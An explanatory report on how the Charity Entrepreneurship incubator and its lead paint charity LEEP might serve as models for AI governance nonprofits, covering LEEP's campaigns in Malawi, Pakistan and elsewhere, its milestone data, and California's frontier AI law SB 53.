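# Incubated Policy Advocacy Charities as Models for New AI Governance Nonprofits

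## What incubated policy charities and AI governance nonprofits are

An *incubated charity* is one that starts in a programme that supplies the idea, training, a co-founder and access to seed money. Charity Entrepreneurship, based in London, has run such a programme since 2018. The organisation behind it renamed itself Ambitious Impact (AIM) in 2024 but kept the older name for the programme. Most of AIM's incubated charities provide goods or services directly to people or animals, but some try to change government policy. The best known of these is the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), which began work in 2020 and asks governments in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) to limit the lead in paint.

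AI governance nonprofits try to influence how governments and companies handle advanced AI. Many of them, like LEEP, have a small staff that must persuade a government to adopt a rule, which must then change what companies do. How much they can borrow from LEEP depends on how much of its success came from the incubator's method and how much came from working on lead paint, a hazard that laboratories can measure and manufacturers can remove at modest cost.

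### How the incubator works

AIM's researchers choose an intervention first and then look for people to run it, whereas most charities begin with a founder who already has a cause. In a round that began in August 2024, the team started with around 240 ideas on income and growth and ended with four, including a campaign for rules on recycling lead-acid batteries. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Trustees’ Annual Report* for the year to March 2025 describes a global health round with the same proportions, and a research staff that had shrunk to three full-time employees. AIM also takes ideas from trusted collaborators and applicants, and judges them by the same criteria.

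Recruiters then choose ten to twenty participants for each programme from thousands of applications. In Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), AIM's chief executive, Samantha Kagel, explained that recruiters look for persistence and a stubborn focus on impact more than credentials or particular experience. Many participants are therefore *generalist founders*, people with no earlier career in the field they are entering. Aaron Boddy, who co-founded the Shrimp Welfare Project through the programme in 2021, had hardly thought about shrimp before, according to AIM (2026). AIM opened a separate track for specialists in April 2026.

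Charity Entrepreneurship's *How it works* sets out the timetable for the eight-week training. For the first five weeks, two of them in London, participants work on short projects with different partners. They draft budgets, plans for measuring results and cost-effectiveness estimates, and learn which idea they want to pursue and whom they can work with. Kagel said that staff now try to provoke disagreements early, because conflict between founders is a common reason sound ideas fail. Each pair spends the last three weeks writing a proposal for its own charity. A network of about thirty individual donors then has a week to read the proposals and question the founders before deciding on grants. The nine charities from the two 2024–25 cohorts raised about $1.3 million in total, an average of roughly $145,000 each.

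By the incubator's own figures, given in the Coefficient Giving interview, the programme had helped launch over 50 organisations as of July 2026, roughly 85% of participants had secured funding for a first year, and about 25% of the organisations had closed within two years. Charity Entrepreneurship also advertises that around 95% of projects get seed funding. That figure is a share of projects rather than participants, so a participant who never settles on a co-founder and an idea presumably lowers the 85% but not the 95%.

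The closure rate covers every kind of charity, so it doesn't show how often those that lobby governments fail. Kagel thinks the rate could be higher, and reserves the word "failure" for organisations that go on for too long with middling impact. One charity that closed, the Maternal Health Initiative, collected its own field data and found that the evidence behind its idea was weaker than it had looked, which Kagel counted as a useful result. A charity that lobbies a ministry can rarely get such a clear answer so soon.

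### Delivering a service and seeking a decision

Ansh, another incubated charity, trains hospital staff in India to give premature babies skin-to-skin care. It treats over 1,600 babies a month. Its managers can count these babies, who will have received care even if Ansh later closes. A policy charity has no such running total. It has a *policy ask*, the specific decision it requests from a government, and it may have changed nothing until the government grants that request. A *policy win* is a binding government decision adopted after advocacy, though the advocacy may not have caused it.

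Policy advocacy is attractive because one campaign can affect a whole country. Among the ideas that Charity Entrepreneurship (2026) offered founders for its September 2026 cohort were mobile clinics for contraception and a campaign for a 20% excise tax on sugary drinks. The clinics cost more with every woman they reach, but the campaign costs about the same whether the country has two million people or twenty million, because the tax applies to every buyer from the day it starts and the treasury collects it. Founders Pledge, which advises donors on where to give, also estimates that governments of low- and middle-income countries spend ten times as much on development programmes as aid agencies and philanthropists combined, so a small improvement in how a ministry uses its budget can outweigh a large donation.

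AIM's forecasts for its 2024–25 launches follow this reasoning. They estimate the dollars spent to avert one *disability-adjusted life year* (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. AIM's researchers expected Respira Health, which offers digital rehabilitation to lung patients in India, to spend $20 per DALY averted. For the three new charities that seek government decisions, they forecast $12 (battery recycling), $8 (road safety) and under $4 (welfare spending in Indian states). These figures are what the researchers hoped for, as all four organisations had only just opened.

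An average of this kind can also hide how uneven the outcomes are. Suppose a $500,000 campaign has a 10% chance of averting 500,000 DALYs and a 90% chance of averting none. Its expected cost is still $10 per DALY, which looks excellent.

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, thought that even well-designed and well-funded advocacy campaigns usually miss their more modest goals. They compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions. Both spent a decade or more preparing, won over parts of business and raised a great deal of money. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt allowed that the difference may have been "mainly a function of dumb luck". Hilton, AIM's research director at the time, was much more optimistic after a few years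 of working on British policy. In Hilton's view, changing policy is "really just not that hard", provided one works out what can change, tells the right officials and accepts that sometimes they will not listen. Hilton was surprised that so few of the incubator's founders wanted to try it.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different kinds of work. Teles and Schmitt had in mind national battles against organised opponents who adapt, while Hilton was describing requests to officials on questions that hardly anyone else was raising. Aidan Alexander, who published AIM's taxonomy of charity ideas in May 2026, framed the distinction for founders as a question of who needs to act and what is preventing them. With lead paint, the regulator is willing to act but lacks test results and technical help, so the work is "closer to a logistics challenge". Tobacco taxes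 require a political campaign because the government faces an industry that fights back.

Alexander concluded that where persuasion is the main difficulty, a charity has to spend years building contacts, and nobody can predict when a political opening will come. Such a charity will often do better to specialise in one jurisdiction and keep several good reforms ready than to carry one narrow ask from country to country. It should also resist pressure for quick results, since rushed approaches can spoil relations with the people it needs. LEEP, by contrast, carries one ask from country to country and reported early wins. So the incubator that produced LEEP does not recommend LEEP's design for every policy charity, and a founder in AI governance has to decide which of Alexander's two situations is closer to their own.

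### From evidence to reduced harm

A policy win does not immediately improve anyone's health. Several steps connect a charity's first research to a public benefit: evidence, a meeting, a commitment, an adopted rule, enforcement, compliance and reduced harm. LEEP publishes unusually full data on its progress through these steps. The counts below come from its *2025 paint program metrics by country* (2026), which covers 42 programmes.

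| Link | What it means for lead paint | Countries, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | LEEP samples paint on the market and tests it for lead | 33 |
| Meeting | LEEP takes the results to a ministry or standards body | no count |
| Commitment | The government agrees goals for a regulation, then drafts one | 18 with goals, 10 with a draft |
| Adopted rule | A binding limit is in place; the recommended one is 90 parts per million (ppm) | 7 |
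| Enforcement | The regulator tests products, warns firms or fines them | 3 |
| Compliance | Manufacturers keep to the limit; LEEP's measure is a repeat study in which lead paint's market share has more than halved | 3 |
| Reduced harm | Fewer children take in lead | LEEP estimates this with a model |

The column is not a survival rate, because LEEP started eleven of its programmes in 2025 and many countries are still at an early stage. The count of seven also leaves out another twelve countries that already had a regulation. The links do not always come in order. In 20 countries, companies with more than half of the lead paint market told LEEP that they were taking steps to reformulate. LEEP's *2025 in Review* (2026) reports that tests in Zimbabwe indicated a major manufacturer had switched to lead-free paint before the government adopted any rule. Even so, the drop from seven adopted rules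 to three governments reporting enforcement is a reason to keep tracking results after a law is adopted.

The early steps in policy advocacy can go quickly. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, LEEP and a government agency began testing paint in July 2025, and officials had drafted and validated a regulation by December. According to LEEP's *New Research Drives Regulatory Action in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, the regulation requires manufacturers to switch to lead-free materials, and LEEP is giving them free technical help. It plans to support enforcement but has not started. LEEP's estimate that the programme may spare 7.9 million children from lead exposure over 35 years therefore depends on steps that nobody has yet tested.

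Commitments, drafts and signatures are *intermediate results*. Hilton describes one example. In a 2021 review of its security and foreign policy, the British government promised to "review our approach to risk assessment". Hilton had spent months pressing for this in a policy paper and in conversations with politicians and civil servants, and the national security adviser later sent Hilton a letter of thanks. The commitment was real, but it bound nobody to a particular change, and Hilton admitted that it was hard to know how much the advocacy had contributed.

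Because a campaign can fail at any step, some planners estimate the odds of each step separately. On Think Tanks' *From instinct to systematic prioritisation* describes how the organisation Future Matters gives a policy separate feasibility scores for the proposal, committee, adoption and implementation stages. If each of the six steps from evidence to reduced harm had an independent 70% chance of success, the whole campaign would succeed about 12% of the time. Even a successful campaign's gains can be lost later. Teles and Schmitt point out that the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, a famous bipartisan success, was gradually undone over the following years.

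*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation. In LEEP's cost-effectiveness analysis for Malawi, its first country, the analysts assumed that Malawi would implement its regulation after one year with LEEP's help and after nine years without it. They gave LEEP credit for the children protected by the earlier date, but acknowledged that the nine years were a guess. If someone else would have tested the paint and brought in the regulation after three years, LEEP would have advanced it by two years instead of eight, and the credit would shrink to about a quarter. Paint testing can't show how long Malawi would have taken without LEEP, so a charity can measure its results well and still be very uncertain about its own impact.

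### What AI governance nonprofits do

AI governance nonprofits do several kinds of work, and one organisation often does more than one kind. Some do research and advise governments on how to use it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should implement its AI law a year after passing it. Others lobby directly. The California Legislature's analysis of that law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), lists Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sources, meaning the outside groups that sponsored it. Others monitor companies, for instance by comparing a developer's safety promises with what it does when it releases a model. In the chain, research supplies evidence, lobbying aims at commitments and adopted rules, and monitoring bears on compliance.

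A *frontier AI law* places duties on the few companies that train the most capable AI models. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first such law in a US state, and New York and Illinois had enacted their own by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). SB 53's main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. They must also implement the framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. In addition, they must publish transparency reports and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who report violations, and the state's attorney general can seek civil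 penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). An inspector can check that a framework exists and that a company follows it, but, unlike with a limit of 90 ppm, no laboratory test shows how much safer the public is as a result.

Charity Entrepreneurship has worked mostly on global health, animal welfare and biosecurity, and EA Forum's *Ambitious Impact* does not list AI governance among its main fields. Four AI governance organisations began outside the incubator: ControlAI, which approached British lawmakers; the Center for AI Policy, which wanted a licensing law from the US Congress; and Encode and Secure AI Project, which worked on state bills. Their records cannot show what incubation would do for an AI nonprofit, but they are useful for testing the incubator's lessons, because these organisations used some of the same methods on a subject where the companies facing regulation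 are among the richest in the world.

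## Lead paint in Malawi: the first campaign

Lucia Coulter was a junior doctor in Britain's National Health Service, mostly in acute and emergency medicine, when she applied to Charity Entrepreneurship's programme. She did not think of herself as an entrepreneur. In a 2023 podcast interview, she told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that she applied partly because a psychiatry placement had left her with reasonable hours. During the programme, which ran remotely in the summer of 2020, she did several short projects with another participant, Jack Rafferty. They worked well together and both liked the incubator's idea of a campaign against lead paint, so they took it up. They founded LEEP that September with a $60,000 grant from Charity Entrepreneurship, which they expected to cover most of a year.

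The founders described themselves as new to the field, but Coulter told Mueller (2021), in *Serving as a “Charity Entrepreneur,” after a Career in Clinical Medicine*, that she thought medicine had prepared her by training her to learn fast and make decisions under stress. The incubator kept mentoring the pair every week after the programme ended. It advised them to test the idea quickly rather than work everything out in advance, and by their second month they were in Malawi.

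### Choosing the country and finding the officials

To pick a country, the founders ranked every country with more than 300,000 births in the previous five years by its level of lead poisoning, whether it lacked a lead paint law, its stability and whether other groups were already working there. Malawi ranked first, but in reply to a reader of their launch announcement, LEEP put the chance of running the first campaign there at about 60%. The founders did not know how much lead paint Malawians were buying or whether officials would agree to meet them.

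Malawi already had a regulation on lead paint, which the founders learned only after they were in touch with officials. They had planned to campaign for a new one. The news site Malawi24 later reported that two mandatory standards of the Malawi Bureau of Standards, MS 280 and MS 388, prohibited any lead in emulsion and decorative gloss paint. Nobody was enforcing these standards, so the founders campaigned for enforcement instead.

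LEEP's two founders got meetings easily. Officials who didn't know them answered their emails and agreed to talk, according to an account LEEP published eight months after its launch. Coulter later said that each contact also suggested the next person to approach. After the founders' first trip in October 2020, most people in government and industry preferred phone or video calls, largely because of the pandemic, which saved LEEP a good deal of travel. In its review of its first year, LEEP (2021) counted nine meetings with Malawian officials and eighteen with paint manufacturers. It spent $73,292 in total that year, two-thirds of it on salaries.

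### How a paint study works

The Ministry of Health and the Bureau approved a study of lead in paint, and the founders ran it with two scientists at the University of Malawi, Stanley Kadammanja and Ephraim Vunain. In November and December 2020 the researchers visited more than twenty shops in Lilongwe, Blantyre and Zomba, looking for every main brand of solvent-based household paint. They found eight brands and bought 23 cans, aiming for a white, a yellow and a red from each brand, or the closest colours on sale. Colour matters because manufacturers use lead compounds as bright yellow and red pigments. Some also use lead in driers, additives that help paint harden, so white paint can contain lead too.

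Wet paint is flammable and awkward to ship, so the researchers dried the samples before sending them to an accredited laboratory at the University of Wisconsin. The laboratory used inductively coupled plasma atomic emission spectrometry, in which the dissolved sample enters an extremely hot gas and each element gives off light at its own wavelengths. The brighter the light at lead's wavelengths, the more lead the sample contains. Results are concentrations by dry weight, so paint at the recommended limit of 90 ppm has 90 milligrams of lead per kilogram of dried paint.

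Thirteen of the 23 cans (57%) were over the limit, according to LEEP's *Study Results*. Twelve were far over it, at more than 600 ppm, and the highest reached 17,000 ppm, or 1.7% lead. Six of the eight brands, including every local one, exceeded the limit in at least one colour. The other two brands were imported from South Africa, which regulates lead in paint.

A study like this is good for showing whether a problem exists and which companies are responsible. It is a poor guide to how much lead paint people buy, because a rarely sold red counts as much as a popular white. It also tests only one can of each colour. The founders had asked shopkeepers which brands sold best, but the 57% is a share of the cans tested, not weighted by their answers.

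The main attraction of a paint study is its low cost. Coulter estimated about $27 a sample and under $5,000 for a whole study, with a week or two to collect and dry the paint and another week for laboratory analysis. In Madagascar, environment ministry officials had been pressing for a lead paint law since 2018 and wanted a study to support their case, but could not find anyone to pay for it. LEEP provided around $4,000 and a protocol.

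A paint study can also give a charity reason not to start a campaign. In February 2021 LEEP tested 19 cans in Botswana, where most household paint came from South Africa, and none exceeded 100 ppm. It shared the results, advised the country to adopt a rule anyway and moved on. *Lead levels of new solvent-based household paints in Zimbabwe and Botswana* (Kambarami, Coulter and colleagues, 2022), later published in a medical journal, reports these findings alongside results from Zimbabwe, where seven of ten samples were over the limit.

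### Why the Bureau acted

The founders took the Malawian results to the Bureau's director of testing, who said inspectors had never looked for lead because the Bureau assumed manufacturers had stopped using it years earlier. The director called the study a "wake-up call", according to LEEP's cost-effectiveness model for Malawi (2021), and in January 2021 confirmed verbally and in writing that the Bureau would start applying its standards. By April the Bureau had told LEEP that it was going ahead with monitoring. The founders had expected getting this far to take one to two years, but it took about three months from the start of their advocacy.

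Doctors and international agencies had known for decades that lead harms children, and the World Health Organization (WHO) was urging governments to act. But officials who believed that local paint contained no lead could accept this and still see no reason to act. The study corrected that belief, which had kept the Bureau from acting. It also gave the founders a reason to ask for a meeting, and it concerned products that the Bureau was already responsible for. Officials had indicated before the study that they would not act without evidence of a problem in Malawi, and they later confirmed that the study's evidence had been decisive.

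Yet local figures had existed before LEEP arrived. Coulter told 80,000 Hours that there was no data to begin with, but in 2020 the founders had cited a 2017 study in which 56% of the Malawian paints tested exceeded 90 ppm, almost the same share as they later found themselves. That study was one of their reasons for choosing Malawi. It had evidently not persuaded the people at the Bureau who could act on it, if they had seen it at all. Local data is therefore only part of the explanation. LEEP also sought the Bureau's approval before its study, took the results to the official in charge of testing, and stayed to help with what followed.

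The request was also easy to grant. The standards were already binding, so the Bureau did not need a vote in parliament. It had equipment for measuring lead, sampled paint twice a year and ran a compulsory certification scheme through which it could discipline manufacturers. Officials only had to add a lead test to their existing checks. LEEP had predicted in its launch announcement that no significant lead paint lobby would oppose regulation, and none appeared.

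Most of the evidence that LEEP caused the change comes from LEEP itself, which reports what officials told it. The timing also supports the claim, because the standards had gone unenforced until a few weeks after the study. Coulter asked officials whether they had already been planning to act, and understood from their answers that lead paint had not been on their agenda. In an interview with Erich for the Effective Altruism Forum, she said that without LEEP, probably nothing would have changed unless someone else had done a paint study.

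### Helping manufacturers to switch

LEEP then approached the four local companies that made all the lead paint in the study. Before the tests, manufacturers had told the founders that they knew about lead in paint but that perhaps other firms were using it. With laboratory results for each brand, LEEP could show the four companies that their own paint contained lead. Some managers may not have known, since chemical suppliers sell the pigments under names that don't mention lead, such as "Lemon Chrome" and "PY34".

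Removing lead from paint means reformulating it, which Coulter compared to baking a cake. If a manufacturer substitutes one pigment for another, it has to adjust the rest of the recipe so that the paint still covers, dries and lasts properly. Not all companies employ chemists who can do this, so LEEP hired a paint technologist, Phil Green, to advise manufacturers free of charge. LEEP also drew up lists of lead-free pigments and driers with their prices and suppliers, because a factory's usual supplier may not stock them, and helped arrange routes for bringing the materials into Malawi. It offered to retest the new paints.

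Technical help does not remove a manufacturer's worry that going lead-free will hurt its business. Suppose lead-free pigments add 2% to a company's costs. If it switches alone, it must either accept a lower profit or raise its price and risk being undercut by a competitor that still uses lead. If every company has to switch, their costs all rise together and people will buy about as much paint as before, so each company can switch at little risk. According to LEEP's account of its first year, all four manufacturers said they were willing to go lead-free if the rule applied to everyone.

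The promise only helps if companies believe that the regulator will enforce the rule. Coulter's later account is less positive than the first-year review. She said that some manufacturers engaged and some "didn't really", and that a few asked whether the Bureau could even test their paint. She concluded that companies seldom reformulate until they expect consequences. Regulators, in turn, hesitate to impose a rule that industry cannot meet. Because LEEP worked with both, it could tell the Bureau that lead-free paint was feasible and tell the companies that enforcement was coming.

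### From a standard on paper to paint on the shelf

The Bureau committed quickly, but turning that commitment into routine enforcement took years. One problem was choosing which paints to test. Coulter said that regulators usually sample white paint, but in LEEP's first study in Malawi, only two of the seven white or cream cans were over the limit, compared with eleven of the sixteen coloured ones. An inspector who bought only white and cream paints would have caught two of the six offending brands.

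The wording of the standards also needed revising, because no laboratory can prove that a paint contains no lead, and the test LEEP uses cannot give a reading below 60 ppm. By August 2021 the Bureau had started to move to a 90 ppm limit, Coulter told Mueller. It later expanded its testing capacity in a new laboratory complex. In 2024 LEEP and a consultancy, Instiglio, trained the Bureau's factory inspectors to recognise lead ingredients and gave them a checklist. The Bureau then sent warning letters to manufacturers that were breaking the rule, according to LEEP's *2024 in Review* (2025). This was at least three years after the director's promise.

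LEEP and the Bureau first measured the effect in September 2023, when they bought 20 cans in Blantyre. Rainbow, Malawi's most popular brand, with 45% of the market by LEEP's estimate, had gone from as much as 17,000 ppm of lead to no detectable lead. Another brand, Monolux, seemed to have replaced its lead driers but was still using lead pigments. LEEP's *Malawi follow-up study results* estimates that the market share of brands selling lead paint had fallen from 67% to 24%. This was slightly better than LEEP's model had predicted.

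The results for individual paints are less encouraging. LEEP's table lists fifteen paints that it tested in both studies. Seven were over 90 ppm in the first study and five in the second. One brand's yellow rose from 760 to 9,600 ppm, and a yellow from a newly tested brand contained 27,000 ppm, more than any can in the first Malawian study. Nearly all of the improvement in the market estimate came from one large company.

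LEEP's latest results, reported in February 2026, show that brands using lead-based ingredients now have only 4% of the market, down from 89% in the first study. But brands with 48% of the market still sell paint above the lead limit, up from 35% in 2024. The gap between the 4% and the 48% is due to contamination. Two major manufacturers have stopped using lead ingredients, yet their paint still tests at roughly 10 to 100 ppm over the limit. In 2021, paints were thousands of ppm over.

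These percentages measure different things, but the press and LEEP have reported several of them as figures for "lead paint in Malawi".

| What the percentage counts | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cans over 90 ppm, out of all 23 in the first study | 57% | – |
| Cans with detectable lead, out of the 15 paints tested both times | 60% or 53% (2021) | 33% (2023) |
| Market share of brands selling lead paint, as estimated in 2023 | 67% (2021) | 24% (2023) |
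| Market share of brands using lead-based ingredients | 89% (2021) | 4% (latest) |
| Market share of brands over the limit | 35% (2024) | 48% (latest) |

The 53% comes from the announcement of the 2023 results, and *New Study Shows Reduction in Lead Paint Levels in Malawi*, a report by the broadcaster Zodiak Malawi, repeated it. LEEP's fuller write-up gives 60% for what appears to be the same comparison. The two figures differ by one can out of fifteen. One of the 2021 cans measured exactly 60 ppm, the lowest level the laboratory reports, so LEEP probably included it in one count but not the other. Neither figure is comparable with the 57%, which covers a different group of cans and uses the higher threshold of 90 ppm.

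The two estimates of lead paint brands' market share in 2021 are harder to reconcile. LEEP put it at 67% in its 2023 report and at 89% in its latest review, without explaining the revision. There are no comprehensive sales data for the market. LEEP arrived at the 2023 shares by asking manufacturers and shopkeepers, and called them approximate. It would therefore be unwise to treat 67%, 24%, 35% and 48% as a single series and conclude that lead paint halved and then doubled.

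Even the rise from 35% to 48% can be misleading. If LEEP still assigns each brand's whole market share to one side of the limit, as it did in 2023, a big company whose paint rises from 85 to 100 ppm raises the total as much as an equally big one that goes back to lead pigments, which is much worse for a child in a newly painted house. A kilogram of dried paint contains 17 grams of lead at 17,000 ppm, but only 0.15 grams at 150 ppm. Scientists don't know exactly how the lead content of paint affects the lead in children's blood, but a reduction that large must matter a great deal. The 48% is useful for judging whether companies obey the limit, but the 4% is a better guide to how much lead is still going onto Malawian walls.

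The breach of the limit is still a failure. In April 2025 LEEP had written that the market was "very close to being completely lead-free", and it expected the last manufacturers to finish reformulating by the middle of that year. It is still looking for the source of the contamination at the two large firms. In other factories it has found lead left in the equipment, and it has tested a pigment labeled "lead-free" that contained 4,000 ppm of lead. If a pigment like that made up 5% of the dried paint, it would add 200 ppm, enough to put an honest manufacturer over the limit.

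LEEP credits Malawi with every milestone on its list except the last, a fall of more than 80% in the market share of lead paint, which no country has reached. The previous milestone is a fall of more than half. Malawi reached it in the 2023 study, but if 89% was also the share over the limit in 2021, the current share of 48% is a fall of only 46%, which narrowly misses the milestone. A country can suffer a setback after it has been credited with a milestone, so LEEP has good reason to keep buying paint to test.

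The founders had drawn a similar lesson from their first months. They had set out to work in countries without a lead paint law, but in Malawi they learned that a binding standard could go unenforced while most local brands broke it. They decided to choose countries by how much lead paint was on sale, whether or not a law existed, and to keep working in each until repeat studies gave convincing evidence that lead paint was disappearing.

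### The founders' doubts about other countries

LEEP's first estimate of its cost-effectiveness in Malawi was very favourable, but the founders warned in 2021 that Malawi might be "a uniquely tractable location". The warning was reasonable because the Bureau was unusually willing, already had a rule, equipment and a certification scheme, and had only four local manufacturers and two imported brands to monitor. A regulator with hundreds of small paint factories and no laboratory would face a much bigger job, even with persuasive test results.

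Other advantages seemed to apply to lead paint campaigns in general. The founders pointed to the low cost of the rule for governments and manufacturers, the strong medical evidence and the growing number of countries with similar laws. They thought these advantages, which a charity working on another subject could not count on, might explain much of their speed. They suggested that one part of their method, the small local study, might suit other areas of policy.

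The founders' main goal for their second year was replication, and they aimed for commitments from two more governments. Coulter said in 2023 that she had been fairly optimistic, but not sure, that other regulators would respond as Malawi's had. In LEEP's later programmes, she said, the stage that took the most time was getting a regulation adopted after the government had agreed that it wanted one, which the founders had been able to skip in Malawi.

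## Lead paint in forty countries: laws, compliance and cost

In its second year, LEEP won one of the two new government commitments it had hoped for. It also started work in six more countries, bringing its total to nine, and manufacturers in two countries began switching to lead-free ingredients. By the end of 2025, it had programmes in 40 countries that account for 76% of births in low- and middle-income countries.

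Policy work involves a lot of waiting for ministries to call meetings or review drafts, and for factories to receive new pigments. In a review of its second year, LEEP explained that it worked in several countries at once so that staff could make progress in one while waiting on another. It advertised for generalist programme managers who would each run programmes in up to three countries. It recommended that other new policy charities also work in several countries at once, but only after finishing a pilot.

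Staff did much of the work by video call and WhatsApp, with interpreters for officials in Niger and Angola. They still travelled, because people told them things over meals and on car journeys that never came up in calls. On these trips they learned that a regulator with a finished draft may still need a local paint study to get it adopted, and that a paint company's chemist almost certainly knows about any lead in its formulas, even if the manager does not.

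LEEP had few contacts in its new countries and no systematic way of finding partners. It recruited Guillermo Olmedo through Global Shapers, a network of young volunteers, and he carried out a paint study in Bolivia. A friend with a large online following tweeted about possible projects, and one reply led to an environmental group that introduced LEEP to the Angolan government. LEEP also met Nasser Hassane, a scholar who worked on a study in Niger. Niger adopted a regulation about three years later, in 2025, and Angola had a draft by then.

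### Milestones and targets

Each year LEEP publishes targets for a fixed list of milestones. The table shows the 2025 targets and results. It counts Indian states separately, so it lists slightly more programmes than countries.

| Milestone | End of 2024 | Target for 2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint study completed | 20 | 30 | 33 |
| LEEP in contact with the makers of most lead paint | 12 | 24 | 22 |
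| New binding regulation | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Makers of over half the lead paint report steps to switch | 10 | 23 | 20 |
| Enforcement goals agreed with the government | 4 | 13 | 11 |
| Government has warned makers of over half the lead paint | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Repeat study: lead paint's market share down by more than 50% | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Repeat study: down by more than 80% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

LEEP did best on paint studies, which its own staff can organise, and worst on the last three rows, which depend on regulators and factories. The exception was regulations, where LEEP reached its target of seven after Burundi, Liberia, Niger, Peru and Sierra Leone each adopted one in 2025. The 20 countries where most of the market is taking steps to switch are weaker evidence of progress, because manufacturers report these steps themselves and ordering a replacement pigment counts as one. Only Pakistan had issued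 penalties.

LEEP's overall goal for the year was to make a "significant step" in places with 35% of LMIC births, and it reached 38.9%. Any new milestone counts as a significant step, including a first paint study. The individual milestones are more informative than the overall figure, because a country can count toward that figure before its laws or paints have changed.

LEEP's targets for 2026 were 14 regulations, 30 programmes in which most of the market is taking steps, and three governments issuing penalties. It had published no new totals by late October. Its announcements since the spring are mostly about grants to local groups and short research projects.

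### Pakistan

Repeat studies in Malawi, Ghana and Pakistan show that lead paint's market share has more than halved. Pakistan, by far the largest of the three, had a rule before LEEP existed. The Pakistan Standards and Quality Control Authority (PSQCA) set a mandatory limit of 100 ppm in 2017, according to Technology Times' *High level lead in paints to endanger health of Pakistan's children* (2023). Many manufacturers ignored it. For *The brighter the worse*, Siddiqui, Coulter and colleagues tested 60 household paints on sale in Karachi and found 24 over the limit. The paints came from 21 brands, 17 of which had high levels of lead, according to LEEP's *Progress on lead paint in Pakistan*. Some brands were advertising their leaded paint as lead-free.

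With LEEP's support, the PSQCA lowered the limit to 90 ppm in 2023. This can't have made much difference by itself, because the worst paints contained about a thousand times the old limit. LEEP also offered manufacturers the same free technical help as in Malawi.

In August and September 2024, LEEP and the PSQCA bought 119 cans of paint in eight cities. As in Malawi, they had to estimate each brand's market share from interviews. LEEP's *Pakistan Follow-up Paint Study Results* (2025) estimates that brands selling lead paint had 41% of the market for oil-based household paint, down from 88% in 2021.

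Of the market share that makes up the 41%, about 7% belongs to 59 small and medium-sized brands in which the laboratory found lead, and the other 34% belongs to informal manufacturers. Nobody tested the informal manufacturers' paint, but the researchers assumed that it still contains lead. If none of it did, the figure would be about 7%. The fall since 2021 does not depend on this assumption, because it comes from 20 brands, with about 47% of the market, whose paint had high levels of lead in earlier tests and no detectable lead in the new ones.

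The date of the 41% figure is less certain. LEEP had reported in April 2025 that lead paint brands' share had fallen from 87% to 58% in an unnamed country of over 200 million people, evidently Pakistan. The researchers kept buying cans until September 2025 from manufacturers that had reformulated, and these purchases probably account for most of the further fall to 41%. They could show which brands had recently stopped using lead, but not which had started again. The figure describes late 2025 better than 2024, and may be slightly too favourable.

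The Karachi journalist Zaib was less impressed, and suggested in *Pakistan sees sharp drop in lead paint* that progress might have stalled. Zaib counted brands instead of market share, and 70% of those tested were still over the limit, compared with 81% in 2021. But the first study covered 21 brands in one city and the second covered 84 in eight, so the second probably included many more small brands. Market share is also a better guide to the paint families use. The brand count does show how much work the regulator has left. It must deal with 59 brands known to be over the limit, including one that sold paint with 82,000 ppm of lead, and it had sent notices to 37 of them in about seven months.

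Zaib also asked what would happen when LEEP scaled back, because Pakistan has relied on laboratories in the United States to test its paint. In 2022 the researcher Nausheen Zaidi sent samples with added lead to a government laboratory in Lahore, which reported that they contained none. Three local laboratories have since passed validation checks, with up to 94% accuracy. The PSQCA's director general, Sayeda Zia Batool, said the country did not have to wait for LEEP and that the work was "a national agenda".

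### Small factories and slow ministries

The brands that still use lead in Pakistan are much harder to deal with than those that have stopped. The 20 brands that switched average more than 2% of the market each, while the remaining 59 have about 0.1% each. LEEP would need to persuade roughly twenty of them to achieve what it did with one average brand from the earlier group. Someone also has to find the informal manufacturers, which may be smaller still.

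LEEP has met the same difficulty in other countries. Its goal is for the makers of at least 80% of the lead paint in each country to be taking steps to switch to lead-free paint, or for all the makers to be doing so where there are only a few. By the end of 2025, only Colombia had reached this goal. LEEP concluded that 50% was achievable but 80% was hard, and that it did not yet know the best way to reach the remaining manufacturers. Working with each manufacturer takes many calls and several visits, whatever its size.

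Governments in upper-middle-income countries have also been slower. LEEP says it found the bureaucracy more complex in Indonesia, Viet Nam and Türkiye and had to adapt its approach. Clare Donaldson, LEEP's executive director, said in *How LEEP Is Eliminating Lead Paint, One Country at a Time* (Gertler, 2026) that industry had pushed back in a few countries, particularly those with larger and more powerful manufacturers. Even lead paint campaigns, then, do not always have the lack of industry lobbying that helped so much in Malawi.

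Some regulations were delayed even without opposition. In 2024 fewer passed than LEEP expected, partly because finished texts were in a backlog of documents awaiting a minister's signature. Enforcement takes longer still, because it requires factory inspections, checks in shops and at the border, laboratory tests and penalties, which different agencies often handle. Manufacturers may also hide leaded products from inspectors. Few regulators in these countries can afford a testing machine, which costs $30,000 to $50,000. An agency could have nearly 1,500 samples analysed abroad for $40,000, at $27 each, but officials told LEEP they disliked sending money out of the country and depending on foreign laboratories.

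LEEP has started to look for alternatives to working country by country. Its staff kept finding the same spray paint from the United Arab Emirates in different markets, so they visited the manufacturer. The company's leaders agreed to reformulate the paint, and LEEP's later tests found that it was lead-free. Donaldson thought LEEP had probably played a part, but said it was hard to know how much credit it deserved.

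### From two founders to 43 staff

LEEP's two founders spent about $73,000 in their first year. LEEP spent $1.58 million in 2024 and $4.9 million in 2025, when its staff grew from 18 to 43. The 2025 spending included about $2.6 million for staff and $870,000 for grants to government agencies and partner organisations. LEEP expected to grow at a similar rate in 2026.

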